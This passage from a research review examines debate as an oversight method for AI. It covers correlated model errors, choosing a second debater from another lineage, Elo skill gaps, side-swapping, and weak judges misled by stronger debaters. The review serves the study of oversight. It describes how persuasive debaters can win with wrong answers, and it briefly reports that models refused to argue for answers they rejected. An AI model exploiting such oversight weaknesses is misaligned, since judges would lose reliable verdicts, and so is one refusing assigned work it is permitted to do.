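For debate, a more useful comparison is between different models and repeated runs of the same model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. It measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. The correlation between errors was 0.906 for two answers from the same model and 0.591 for two answers from different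 models. On 500 questions from a school science competition, the correlations were 0.887 and 0.557.

Fortuna and Bertalanič explain the high figure for repeated runs by splitting each error into the model's average error on that question, which all runs share, and random variation between runs. The shared part made up about 91% of the variation in a typical model's errors. Average errors differ between models, but they tend to be in the same direction on a given question. For example, all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, although this pattern explained only about a sixth of the shared part. Errors in the answer key played a small role.

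The models tested were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike than models from different families, so the results support using a different model more clearly than using a different family.

### Do newer models differ more?

The few results on recent models are narrow and point in different directions. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), which had models guess the coefficients of statistical regressions, reports a correlation of 0.957 between the errors of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 34 coefficients. The correlation between two Gemini models was 0.986, so changing the developer made almost no difference. Much of the similarity on real data seems to come from a single misreading. A regression coefficient describes a variable's effect when the other variables stay fixed, but the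 models' guesses leaned towards the variable's overall relationship with the outcome. When the researchers removed this tendency, the correlations on the real datasets fell. In a debate, two models that misunderstand the question in the same way might not notice each other's mistake.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a small exploratory comparison of GPT and Claude models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT chose the same wrong answers as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than expected by chance, but the evidence for the larger Claude Opus 4.7 was inconclusive.

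Other tests found clearer differences. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave three models five attempts each at a physics task with several stages. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three times, GPT-5.5 twice and Gemini 3.1 Pro once, and each tended to fail at a different point. Claude, for example, passed the opening stage every time, while Gemini passed it once. With only five attempts per model, some of these differences may be due to chance. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which covers 500 everyday calculations, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers had correlations of only about 0.38 to 0.54 with those of most other models. Models from two developers may therefore make nearly the same mistakes on one task and usefully different ones on another.

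### From correlation to missed flaws

To see what correlation would mean for a debate, suppose that each debater misses a certain kind of flaw with probability *p*. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that the misses are independent and 1 means that the debaters always miss the same flaws. The probability that both miss a flaw, so that the judge never hears of it, is

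*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the probability of a joint miss if the debaters are independent, and the rest is the excess due to correlation. With the 20% miss rate from the earlier example, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Both debaters miss the flaw | Opponent misses it, if the first debater has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 100% |

When the correlation between the debaters' errors is 0.5, the judge misses three times as many flaws as when their errors are independent, but 40% fewer than when both debaters always miss the same flaws.

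Correlation matters even more when misses are rare. If each debater misses only 2% of flaws, two independent debaters both miss 1 in 2,500. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss about 1 in 100, or 25 times as many. This makes the trend that Goel and colleagues found more worrying. If better training halves each debater's probability of missing a flaw from 0.2 to 0.1, but the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the probability that both miss it falls only from 0.088 to 0.082. The higher correlation cancels nearly all of the benefit of improving the individual debaters.

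The published figures are not suitable values for ρ in this formula. The match rate of 0.60 on HELM is not a correlation, and it covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often both are wrong. CAPA also counts agreement on right answers. Spiro's correlation is between the size and direction of numerical errors, and the outcome, which is part of both errors, contributes to it. Even a proper correlation between wrong answers depends on the mix of questions, because adding very easy and very hard ones raises it. Most importantly, all of these tests measure how models answer questions, whereas ρ concerns whether they find flaws in an argument.

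Copies of one model also have a correlation below 1, so assuming they are perfectly correlated overstates the benefit of using a different lineage. In Ding's data, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question matched its most common answer, but only 46% did on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Two runs of one model can therefore differ a great deal when the task needs long reasoning. If copies had a correlation of 0.9 and models from different lineages 0.6, with *p* at 0.2, using different lineages would reduce the probability of a joint miss from 0.184 to 0.136, or by about a quarter. Wrongly assuming that copies always miss the same flaws would put the reduction at about a third.

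### Can a model see the flaw in an answer it would have given?

A model that gives a wrong answer may still recognise the mistake when someone else makes it. In the vacation example, Bob might not think of expedited passport service when he plans a trip, but if Alice claims that no passport can arrive in time, he may know this is false. So two models could give the same wrong answer in a test without sharing a blind spot in a debate.

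In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and then asked them either to produce the fact or to check whether a given version was correct. The models consistently learned to check a fact before they learned to produce it. When training continued on unrelated material, they quickly lost the ability to produce facts but kept more of the ability to check them.

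GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real share prices and basketball scores. They could supply and recognise facts that the web covers well, but could do neither for facts with very little coverage. When coverage was moderate, they could often recognise a fact that they could not supply. Counting shared wrong answers therefore probably overestimates how often models share blind spots in factual disputes, at least for facts with moderate coverage.

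Comparing models' answers can also miss mistakes they share. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on an updated version of a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked for it but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. Two debaters with this flaw would do well on a test that asks for the answer, then leave an outdated claim unchallenged in a debate. Using models from separate lineages might not help, since real updates rarely state that the old fact is wrong, and both developers may have trained on the same old pages.

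Seeing another answer doesn't always prompt a model to correct its own. In the Fermi experiment, copies of one model read one another's estimates and revised their own over several rounds. Their estimates moved much closer together, but their shared error barely changed. The debate was cooperative, though, and nobody told the models to attack an estimate. Telling them to attack might produce more objections, but they could also object to correct answers.

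To measure ρ directly, researchers would ask each model to attack arguments with known flaws, record which flaws it finds, and count how often two models miss the same one. They would also need to run each model twice, to see how much of the difference between lineages also appears between two runs of the same model. Finally, they would need to include sound arguments, to check that the models don't object to everything.

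## Why do separately built models converge, and how can a different one be found?

Models from different developers probably make the same mistakes for several reasons. Developers train on much of the same web text, sometimes use other models' outputs, and sometimes start from the same base model. They also use similar post-training methods and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. Some test questions add to the measured similarity because nearly every model picks the same wrong answer. Researchers have measured how similarity varies with post-training, architecture and question difficulty, but they have mostly inferred the effects of shared text, copied outputs and shared benchmarks. A developer choosing a second debater therefore has to test how the candidates behave rather than rely on who built them.

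### Post-training, architecture and the questions themselves

In an appendix to their study of the similarity score CAPA, Goel and colleagues compared base models, which have only been through pretraining, with instruction-tuned models, which developers have fine-tuned to follow requests. Similarity rose with accuracy in both groups, but faster among the instruction-tuned models. Goel and colleagues suggest that this is because developers fine-tune on similar sets of instructions. This is an inference, since they measured the models' answers and not the overlap between the datasets.

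They also tested architecture, using two models of about 7 billion parameters from the Falcon3 family. One is a transformer, the usual design, and the other uses Mamba, a design that processes text by updating a running summary. They compared both with transformers from Meta and Mistral whose accuracy was close to that of the Mamba model. The CAPA scores were:

| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
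|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Every instruction-tuned pair was more alike than the matching base pair. Similarity rose most between transformers from different developers, which ended up more alike than the two Falcon models. Some of the rise may come from the similarity score, CAPA, because instruction tuning could raise it by making models more confident, even if their preferred answers stayed the same. For example, if two identical models each give 40% probability to the same wrong option and 20% to each of the other three on every question, their CAPA is only 0.04. If both become certain of that wrong option, their CAPA rises to 1.

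Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture probably matters less than training data and fine-tuning, since the two Falcon base models were the most similar base pair despite their different designs. But architecture may still have some effect. In their figures, the Mamba model was less than half as similar to Llama and Mistral as the Falcon transformer was, both before and after instruction tuning. With only one Mamba model, it's hard to know whether its design or something about its training caused this.

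Goel and colleagues checked whether hard questions explain the trend by grouping questions according to how many models answered them correctly. Average similarity was almost the same at every level of difficulty, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. This fits the findings of Jo and colleagues, who still saw clusters of similar models on the Hugging Face leaderboard after accounting for difficulty.

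Models can also make the same mistake because one wrong option is tempting. CAPA doesn't adjust for this, so a popular wrong option raises the score even for models with nothing in common. Tempting options can't explain all the agreement, because Tieman and Markou adjusted for them and still found some excess. Shared training may also be partly why an option is tempting, since many web pages can repeat the same misconception.

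### Shared text, copied outputs and shared benchmarks

The main evidence that shared web text makes models converge is that they repeat the same human mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% had security vulnerabilities, and the models made broadly the same errors at similar rates. Ghanem attributes this to insecure public code in the training data. That is plausible, but the same pattern could appear if C makes certain mistakes easy.

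Training on other models' outputs could spread one model's errors to another developer's model. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found overlaps that look like a sign of such training. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or have model-written text in their training data, but say the causes are unclear because developers keep the details private. Both models could also have learned these phrases from real advertisements.

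A common base model is the most plausible cause, since two models that start from the same weights start with the same gaps. For example, the two related Llama models described earlier gave nearly identical wrong answers. Shared benchmarks are also a plausible cause, but there is little direct evidence for this. If every developer fixes the errors that popular tests expose, the errors those tests miss could remain in every model.

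To separate these causes, researchers would have to train models that differ in one factor at a time, which is expensive. Goel and colleagues add that making a model less similar to others without harming its abilities is an open problem.

### Why a different developer is weak evidence

Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems checking each other's work can share:

- training data
- base weights and other ancestry
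- training procedure and vendor
- tools and prompts
- method of checking
- the standard they check against

Changing the vendor deals with the third and part of the second. Two companies with separate staff, managers and budgets meet the usual engineering standard for independent verification, even if both fine-tune the same open model.

The list also suggests changes that don't involve a new developer. A program that runs code or checks a formal proof does not share a language model's blind spots for the kinds of error the program can detect. In a debate about software, giving Bob a code analyser might add more independence than replacing him with another company's model that only reads the code.

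### Programs that failed together

Software engineers have faced the same problem for decades. In N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates to 1978, several teams each write a program from the same specification. The versions run together and vote on the output, so two correct versions out of three can outvote a faulty one. This works only if the versions usually fail on different inputs.

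*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions, and each ran on a million test inputs, according to the engineer Jack Ganssle. The individual versions were extremely reliable (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*), but more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the one problem their programmers solved. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing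 it.

A model by the researchers Eckhardt and Lee, which Ghanem applies to AI systems, explains how separate authors can fail together. For a debate, let *b*(*x*) be the probability that Alice makes an error on question *x*, and let *t*(*x*) be the probability that Bob misses it. If their failures on any given question are independent, the probability that an error gets past both is

average of *b*(*x*)*t*(*x*) = (average of *b*) × (average of *t*) + covariance of *b* and *t*

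The covariance is positive when the same questions tend to be hard for both models, as in the earlier example. Its effect can be much larger when errors are rare. If *b* and *t* are both 1% on nine questions out of ten and 50% on the tenth, the joint failure rate is 2.5%, about seven times the 0.35% you get by multiplying the averages.

Two models from different developers usually have more in common than two programmers do, because they have read much of the same text. Coding models have made the old experiment easy to repeat. Ghanem reports that two preprints from 2026 did so with coding agents, AI systems that write and run code, and found that the agents' programs often failed together.

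A second version can still help, because two versions can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, yet less often than one fails alone. According to Ghanem, Littlewood and Miller later showed that forcing teams to use different methods can in theory make joint failures even rarer than independence would. In the formula, this happens when the covariance is negative, meaning that Bob tends to do better on the questions where Alice does worse.

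### Can ordinary answers reveal a different lineage?

If developers won't disclose how they trained a model, comparing its answers with another model's might show how different the two are. Jiang and colleagues had more than 70 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means the same. Answers to the same request from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

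Much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed responses from 43 of the models and found that two answers to one request typically have a similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. The shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity, because the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But neither study has a reliable human comparison, so it is unclear whether people's answers would vary more. For example, 90% of the models' metaphors about time compared it to a river, a comparison people have made since antiquity.

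For choosing debaters, it matters more whether models that answer alike also fail alike. Tieman and Markou tested this in September 2026 with 38 models and the same 100 requests. As well as comparing meanings, they used a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two answers compress much better together than separately, they share patterns. With *C* for compressed length, the distance between answers *x* and *y* is

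(*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) / the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together, their distance is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. Some of this distance reflects only which characters the answers use, so Tieman and Markou shuffled each answer, measured the distances again, and kept the part that the shuffled distances did not predict. They then checked whether this measure predicted how often each of the 703 model pairs gave the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks.

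Pairs whose patterns differed more failed together less often. After adjusting for accuracy and similarity in meaning, the average rank correlation between pattern difference and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, though the interval excluded zero on only four. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different, which was still above chance. Distance in meaning showed no clear relationship with shared failure once accuracy was held constant, so the similarity in meaning that Jiang and colleagues measured is a poor guide to choosing an opponent.

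The effect is too small to decide between two candidates. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for less than 5% of the variation that remains after the adjustments. The correlation also depends on how the analysis adjusts for accuracy. Before the adjustment for meaning, it was −0.148, and a simpler linear adjustment for accuracy reduced it to −0.026. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing distant models improves a team, and none of the models debated. But their measure needs no answer key, so it could help narrow a long list of candidates.

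### Testing candidates on the first model's errors

A more direct test is to find out whether a candidate is right where the first model is wrong:

1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble the intended task, preferably unpublished ones that no developer could have trained on.
2. Run the first model and every candidate on them, and run the first model a second time for comparison.
3. Compare accuracy, and set aside candidates that are much weaker or stronger, because unequal skill can affect the verdict.
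4. Among the questions that the first model got wrong, count how many each candidate got right.
5. Repeat the count for the best candidate on fresh questions, since the winner of a comparison may have been lucky.

The questions should be open-ended where possible. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a candidate that guesses at random would correctly answer about a quarter of those the first model got wrong, without being able to explain any of them.

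In this invented example, the first model answers 1,000 open questions and gets 800 right and 200 wrong. Candidate A is a close relative of it, B is a weak model from another developer, and C is a strong model from another developer.

| | Accuracy | Gives a different answer | Right where the first model is wrong | Wrong where the first model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, second run | 80% | 6% | 24 of 200 (12%) | 24 of 800 |
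| Candidate A | 81% | 7% | 30 of 200 (15%) | 20 of 800 |
| Candidate B | 50% | 45% | 40 of 200 (20%) | 340 of 800 |
| Candidate C | 79% | 21% | 80 of 200 (40%) | 90 of 800 |

C is the best choice because it corrects twice as many of the first model's errors as B while disagreeing with it less than half as often. Selecting for disagreement alone would pick B, which corrects only 40 errors in 450 disagreements and, for each one, gets eight or nine questions wrong that the first model had right. A is the most accurate, but it corrects barely more errors than a second run of the first model.

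The number of errors limits this test's precision. With 200 errors, C's rate of 40% has a margin of about 7 percentage points either way, and A's small lead over the second run could easily be chance. A first model that is right 98% of the time would have to answer 10,000 questions to produce 200 errors.

Real models may correct far fewer errors than their accuracy suggests. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues paired small models with larger ones on 15 tasks with two possible answers. After training on correct answers, the larger models averaged 86.3% accuracy and the smaller ones 79.2%. At least one of the two was right 89.2% of the time, so the smaller models correctly answered only about a fifth of the questions the larger ones got wrong, compared with 79% if their errors had been independent. Some of that fifth may be luck, because training a model on a different random sample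 of the data changed about 11% of its answers.

A model that answers a question correctly may still miss the flaw in an opponent's argument. For the best one or two candidates, a developer could add a test based on a ratio that Ghanem proposes. The candidate criticises faulty arguments by the first model, then arguments with similar flaws from an unrelated source. If it misses 45% of the first model's flaws and 30% of the others, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence, and a higher one means that the candidate misses this opponent's flaws more often than similar flaws from elsewhere.

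All of these tests except the compression measure need known answers, but debate is meant for questions that people cannot easily check. Developers would have to use easier questions, or ones whose answers became known later, and hope that the differences carry over. Tieman and Markou's result gives some reason for that hope, because differences in how models answered open-ended requests weakly predicted how they failed on unrelated tests.

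## What happens when one debater is stronger than the other?

An opponent chosen because it corrects many of the first model's errors may still be a much weaker or much stronger debater than that model. Two copies of the same model avoid this problem because they are equally strong. When the debaters are unequal, the stronger one wins some debates simply because it is stronger, including some in which it argues for the wrong answer. This makes the judge's verdict a less reliable guide to the truth.

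### Losing with the right answer

In the vacation example, Bob might fail to answer Alice's objection about the passport because of a gap in knowledge, reasoning or persuasive skill. The gap is in knowledge if he has never heard of expedited service. It is in reasoning if he knows how long the service takes and when the trip starts, but doesn't work out that the passport would arrive in time. It is in persuasive skill if he works this out but buries the point in a long paragraph about beaches. The judge misses the same point in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A search tool could supply missing knowledge, and more time to think might help with reasoning, but neither helps a debater who has the right reply and presents it badly.

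An experiment by Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, suggests that a model can learn more of the answers without becoming a better debater. They turned 50 exam questions into debates among 11 models. One model defended the official answer, and the other chose and defended a different one. The two then swapped roles, and GPT-4o judged without seeing which answer was official. Cao and Zhao also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the test questions. Its accuracy on them rose from 50% to 82%, but it won only 46% of its debates against the original version. This is partly because the rules give the defender the official answer anyway, so memorising it brings little advantage. The fine-tuned model still had to explain why the answer was right, and it had not become better at that.

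Across the 11 models, the more accurate ones were mostly also the better debaters. But GPT-4o answered 72% of the questions correctly and won 581 of its 1,000 debates, while Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 60% correctly and won 621. With 50 questions, the difference in accuracy is six answers, so the exact order means little. Still, a developer who matches two debaters on test accuracy, as in the procedure described earlier, cannot assume they will be equally persuasive.

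### A worked example with Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength, make it possible to calculate what a gap does to the verdict. The difference between two ratings gives each side's chance of winning:

P(Alice wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Bob's rating − Alice's rating)/400))

Two debaters with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a debater with a 400-point lead is favored 10 to 1. Khan and colleagues used this formula to rate debaters. The rating reflects everything that helps a debater win, including whether a judge likes its style.

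Suppose arguing for the correct answer adds 100 points to a debater's rating, and Alice's rating is normally 200 points higher than Bob's. When Alice has the correct answer, she leads by 300 points and wins 85% of debates. When Bob has it, he is 100 points behind and wins 36%. If each has the correct answer half of the time, the correct answer wins 60% of debates on average, compared with 64% when the debaters are equally strong.

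Bob is there because he has different blind spots from Alice and can catch her mistakes. When she is wrong and he has the correct answer, he wins 36% of the debates, whereas an equally strong opponent who saw the mistake would win 64%. The average loss is only 4 percentage points because Alice wins more often when she is right, and in those debates she didn't need correcting.

If Bob is the stronger debater by 200 points, he wins 85% of the debates in which he is right and Alice is wrong. He also wins 64% of the debates in which he is wrong and she is right, so he defeats many correct answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often each of them is right.

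### Running each debate twice

Side-swapping can protect the judge from much of this imbalance. The developer runs the debate twice, with the debaters switching sides the second time, and accepts an answer only if it wins both debates. Otherwise, the developer treats the question as undecided.

When the debaters are equally strong, the correct answer wins both debates about 41% of the time (0.64 × 0.64), and the wrong answer wins both about 13% of the time (0.36 × 0.36). The procedure therefore decides 54% of questions, and 76% of those decisions are correct. With the 200-point gap, the correct answer wins both debates 30.6% of the time (0.85 × 0.36), and the wrong answer wins both 9.7% of the time (0.15 × 0.64). The share of decided questions falls to 40%, but 76% of the decisions are still correct.

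| Skill gap in Elo points | Correct answer wins if the stronger debater has it | Correct answer wins if the weaker debater has it | Average | Questions decided by side-swapping | Correct among those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 64% | 64% | 54% | 76% |
| 200 | 85% | 36% | 60% | 40% | 76% |
| 400 | 95% | 15% | 55% | 19% | 76% |

The last column stays constant because the skill gap cancels out. If the advantage of arguing for the correct answer is *t* and the skill gap is *g*, the odds that the correct answer wins are 10^((*t* + *g*)/400) when the stronger debater has it and 10^((*t* − *g*)/400) when the weaker one does. Multiplying the two gives 10^(2*t*/400), the odds that the correct answer wins both debates rather than losing both. When *t* is 100, these odds are about 3.2 to 1, or 76%.

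On the undecided questions, one debater won with both answers. By counting how often each debater does this, a developer can estimate the skill gap without knowing which answers are correct. The ratio of the two counts is 10^(2*g*/400), which depends only on the skill gap *g*. With a 200-point gap, for example, Alice wins with both answers on 54% of all questions and Bob on 5%, a ratio of 10 to 1.

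### Where the example is too simple

The calculation assumes the two debates on a question are independent. In practice, the same judge reads about the same question twice, and some wrong answers are easy for anyone to defend. Suppose arguing for the correct answer gives a debater a 300-point advantage on half of the questions and a 100-point disadvantage on the other half, so the average advantage is still 100 points. Two equal debaters would then reach the correct answer in 60% of single debates. Side-swapping would raise this to only 66% on decided questions, because a wrong answer that is easy to defend tends to win both debates.

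The example also assumes that the advantages add up, so that having the correct answer gives every debater the same number of extra points. Khan and colleagues rated each model separately for debates in which it had the correct answer and those in which it had the wrong one. In their experiments, more persuasive debaters gained more points from having the correct answer.

This matters when a developer considers replacing one of two copies of a model with a weaker model from another lineage. Under the formula, truth's advantage in a debate is the average of the two models' advantages from being right. If Alice's rating is 160 points higher when she is right and Bob's is 40 points higher, truth's advantage is 100 points when they debate each other, as in the example, and 160 points when two copies of Alice do. The correct answer would win 72% of debates between the copies and 60% of those between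 Alice and Bob. With side-swapping, 86% of the decisions would be correct for the copies and 76% for the mixed pair. Swapping sides removes the effect of Bob's lower rating, but it doesn't make up for his smaller advantage from being right.

### How large are the gaps between real models?

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament in 2024 with 20 debaters built from four models, mostly by having a model write several arguments and selecting the most persuasive. Each debater played four matches, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The choice of underlying model affected persuasiveness more than selecting among arguments did. All four models are now well out of date, but the experiment established how to measure a skill gap without an answer key.

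They also read every transcript that had led a human judge to the wrong answer. In debates, the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater with the correct answer, usually because it had quoted the wrong parts of the story. These debates were between copies of the same model, so a debater can lose with the correct answer even when its opponent is equally skilled. A weaker debater would presumably do so more often.

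Khan and colleagues' results for consultancy suggest what happens when the gap is very large. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. If Bob is too weak to answer Alice, the judge is in effect listening to a consultant. Improving Alice alone could then make the judge less accurate, although the researchers didn't test this.

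The gaps in Cao and Zhao's tournament were often larger than the 200 points in the example. Stronger models typically won 70% to 90% of their debates against weaker ones, which corresponds to leads of roughly 150 to 380 points. Mistral 7B, the weakest model, won only 10% of its debates against DeepSeek V3 when defending the official answer.

Their results for Llama 3.1 8B against DeepSeek V3 allow the same calculation as the worked example. Llama won 22% of debates when it defended the official answer and 12% when it argued against it, so the official answer won 88% of the time when DeepSeek defended it and 55% on average. The skill gap was about 280 Elo points, and defending the official answer was worth about 60. Both figures are rough because there were only 50 questions per role. The rules also inflate the value of the official answer, because its defender wins if the judge has not reached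 a verdict after five rounds.

Cao and Zhao repeated a smaller, four-debater tournament under seven judges. Six judges ranked the debaters in the same order, with Mistral Large first, then GPT-4o mini, Mixtral 8×7B and Mistral 7B. The seventh judge, Mistral 7B, kept failing to write its verdict in the required form, so the system recorded a win for the defender by default. Cao and Zhao see the six judges' agreement as evidence that weak models can judge stronger ones.

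The judges' identical rankings are less reassuring for oversight, because they show that the judges agree about which model argues better, not that the judges find the right answer. Every debater defended the official answer in half of its debates and attacked it in the other half, so a judge who always picked the better debater would produce the same ranking but be right only half of the time.

The gap also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o as judge, Mistral Large won 215 of its 300 debates and Mistral 7B won 68. With Llama 3.1 8B as judge, Mistral Large won 167 and Mistral 7B won 127. Khan and colleagues also found that stronger judges separated good debaters from bad ones more sharply and were more accurate at every level of debater skill. A gap measured with one judge may therefore be wrong for another.

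### Models that already disagree

Most debate experiments assign each model an answer to defend. Jiang and colleagues, in their study of collaborative disagreement resolution, instead paired models from different developers and let each defend the answer it had chosen. One pair was OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI. The models first answered very hard multiple-choice questions separately, and the researchers kept the 620 on which exactly one of the pair was right.

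Two much weaker models, GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemma 3 4B, served as judges. In the debate condition, each model defended its original answer for five rounds. For comparison, the judges also read independent advice from both models, as in double consultancy. In cooperative resolution, the two models looked for the point on which they disagreed, and either could adopt the other's answer. The percentages of correct verdicts, averaged over the judges and three sets of questions, were:

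| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| After debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| After independent advice | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| After cooperative resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger model's own answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

The last row is the result least favorable to cross-lineage debate. Claude and Kimi were right more often than their opponents, so a judge who ignored the arguments and always sided with those two would have been right 64.6% of the time. Judges who read the debates did about as well as if they had picked between the two answers at random. Judges did better with the same models' separate cases than with their debates.

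Debate can still work when the stronger model is right and the proof is easy to check. In one question, the models had to say which intermediate result they needed to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7. GPT-4o defended 6 but never produced a complete solution, which Claude pointed out repeatedly. Claude defended 3/7 and showed that (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. The judge, GPT-4o mini, had chosen 6 when it answered alone, but picked 3/7 after the debate. But few of the questions have a proof that a weak judge can verify in one line. On the hardest set, from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the judges were right only 33% to 44% of the time after debate.

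Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the judges chose each model, so we cannot tell directly whether the judges simply sided with the stronger one. In a second test, the researchers removed questions until each model was right about half of the time. Accuracy after debate, averaged over the 12 combinations of models, judges and questions, then fell to about 42%. We would expect this fall if the judges leaned towards the stronger model, which was now right less often, but it is only indirect evidence.

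Judges favouring the stronger model cannot fully explain this result, though. In the Elo example, even a huge rating gap only pulls the average towards 50%, as long as arguing for the true answer gives some advantage. If the judges were choosing between the two models' answers, an average of 42% means they found the wrong answers more convincing. The selection of questions may have contributed, because each had a wrong answer attractive enough to mislead one strong model, which could easily mislead a weak judge too.

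The selection also means that the 49.2% is accuracy only on disputed questions. It leaves out questions that both models got right, which are probably the easier ones, and questions that both got wrong. A system that used debate only to settle disputes would be more than 49.2% accurate overall if the models were usually right when they agreed.

More importantly, Jiang and colleagues did not run a control in which two copies of Claude argued over the same pairs of answers, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of hard questions and weak judges. In several earlier experiments where nothing was hidden from the judges, including those by Kenton and colleagues, weak judges had already gained little from debates between copies of the same model.

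The experiment does show an advantage of mixed pairs. Their disagreements arose naturally, so neither model had to defend an answer it had rejected. Two copies of a model usually give the same answer, apart from random variation between runs, so someone has to assign one of them the other side. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models sometimes refused to argue for an answer they considered wrong, and argued more effectively for what they already believed. Developers can also use natural disagreements to find the questions that need attention. Side-swapping loses part of this advantage, because each model must argue against its own answer in the second debate. Jiang and colleagues swapped only the order in which the judge read the arguments, so each model kept the answer it had chosen.

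Cooperative resolution had the highest overall accuracy, but it is a different kind of oversight from debate. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judge therefore contributed almost nothing, and the result depended on which model changed its answer. GPT-4o did so in 86% of its recorded moves, compared with 46% for Claude, and the researchers note that Claude dominated the outcome. For that pair, cooperation was less accurate than independent advice. The method also assumes that both models are trying to find the truth, whereas debate is meant to be useful even when one is not.

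### The minimum for a second debater

A second debater needs some knowledge that the judge lacks, but it doesn't have to be as capable as the first debater. The best evidence on how much knowledge it needs comes from Elasky and colleagues. In their version of debate, a proposer answers a question and defends the answer, a critic chooses whether to agree, and the judge then decides whether the answer is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the judge sees only the proposer's arguments.

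The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which is the average of a judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The F1 score for each class combines precision (the share of answers the judge put in that class that belong there) and recall (the share of answers belonging in that class that the judge put there). A judge who approves every answer scores poorly on macro-F1. If 70 out of 100 answers are correct, that judge has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because the F1 score for incorrect answers is zero.

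Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, on competitive programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles:

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved by debater | Solved by judge | Change in macro-F1, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
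| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first three improvements were statistically significant, although the first was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The last two changes could easily be due to chance. How much better the debater was at solving problems doesn't explain the difference. Qwen3.5-122B helped its judge despite a lead of under 9 percentage points in problems solved, while Qwen3.5-35B led its judge by 13 points and didn't help.

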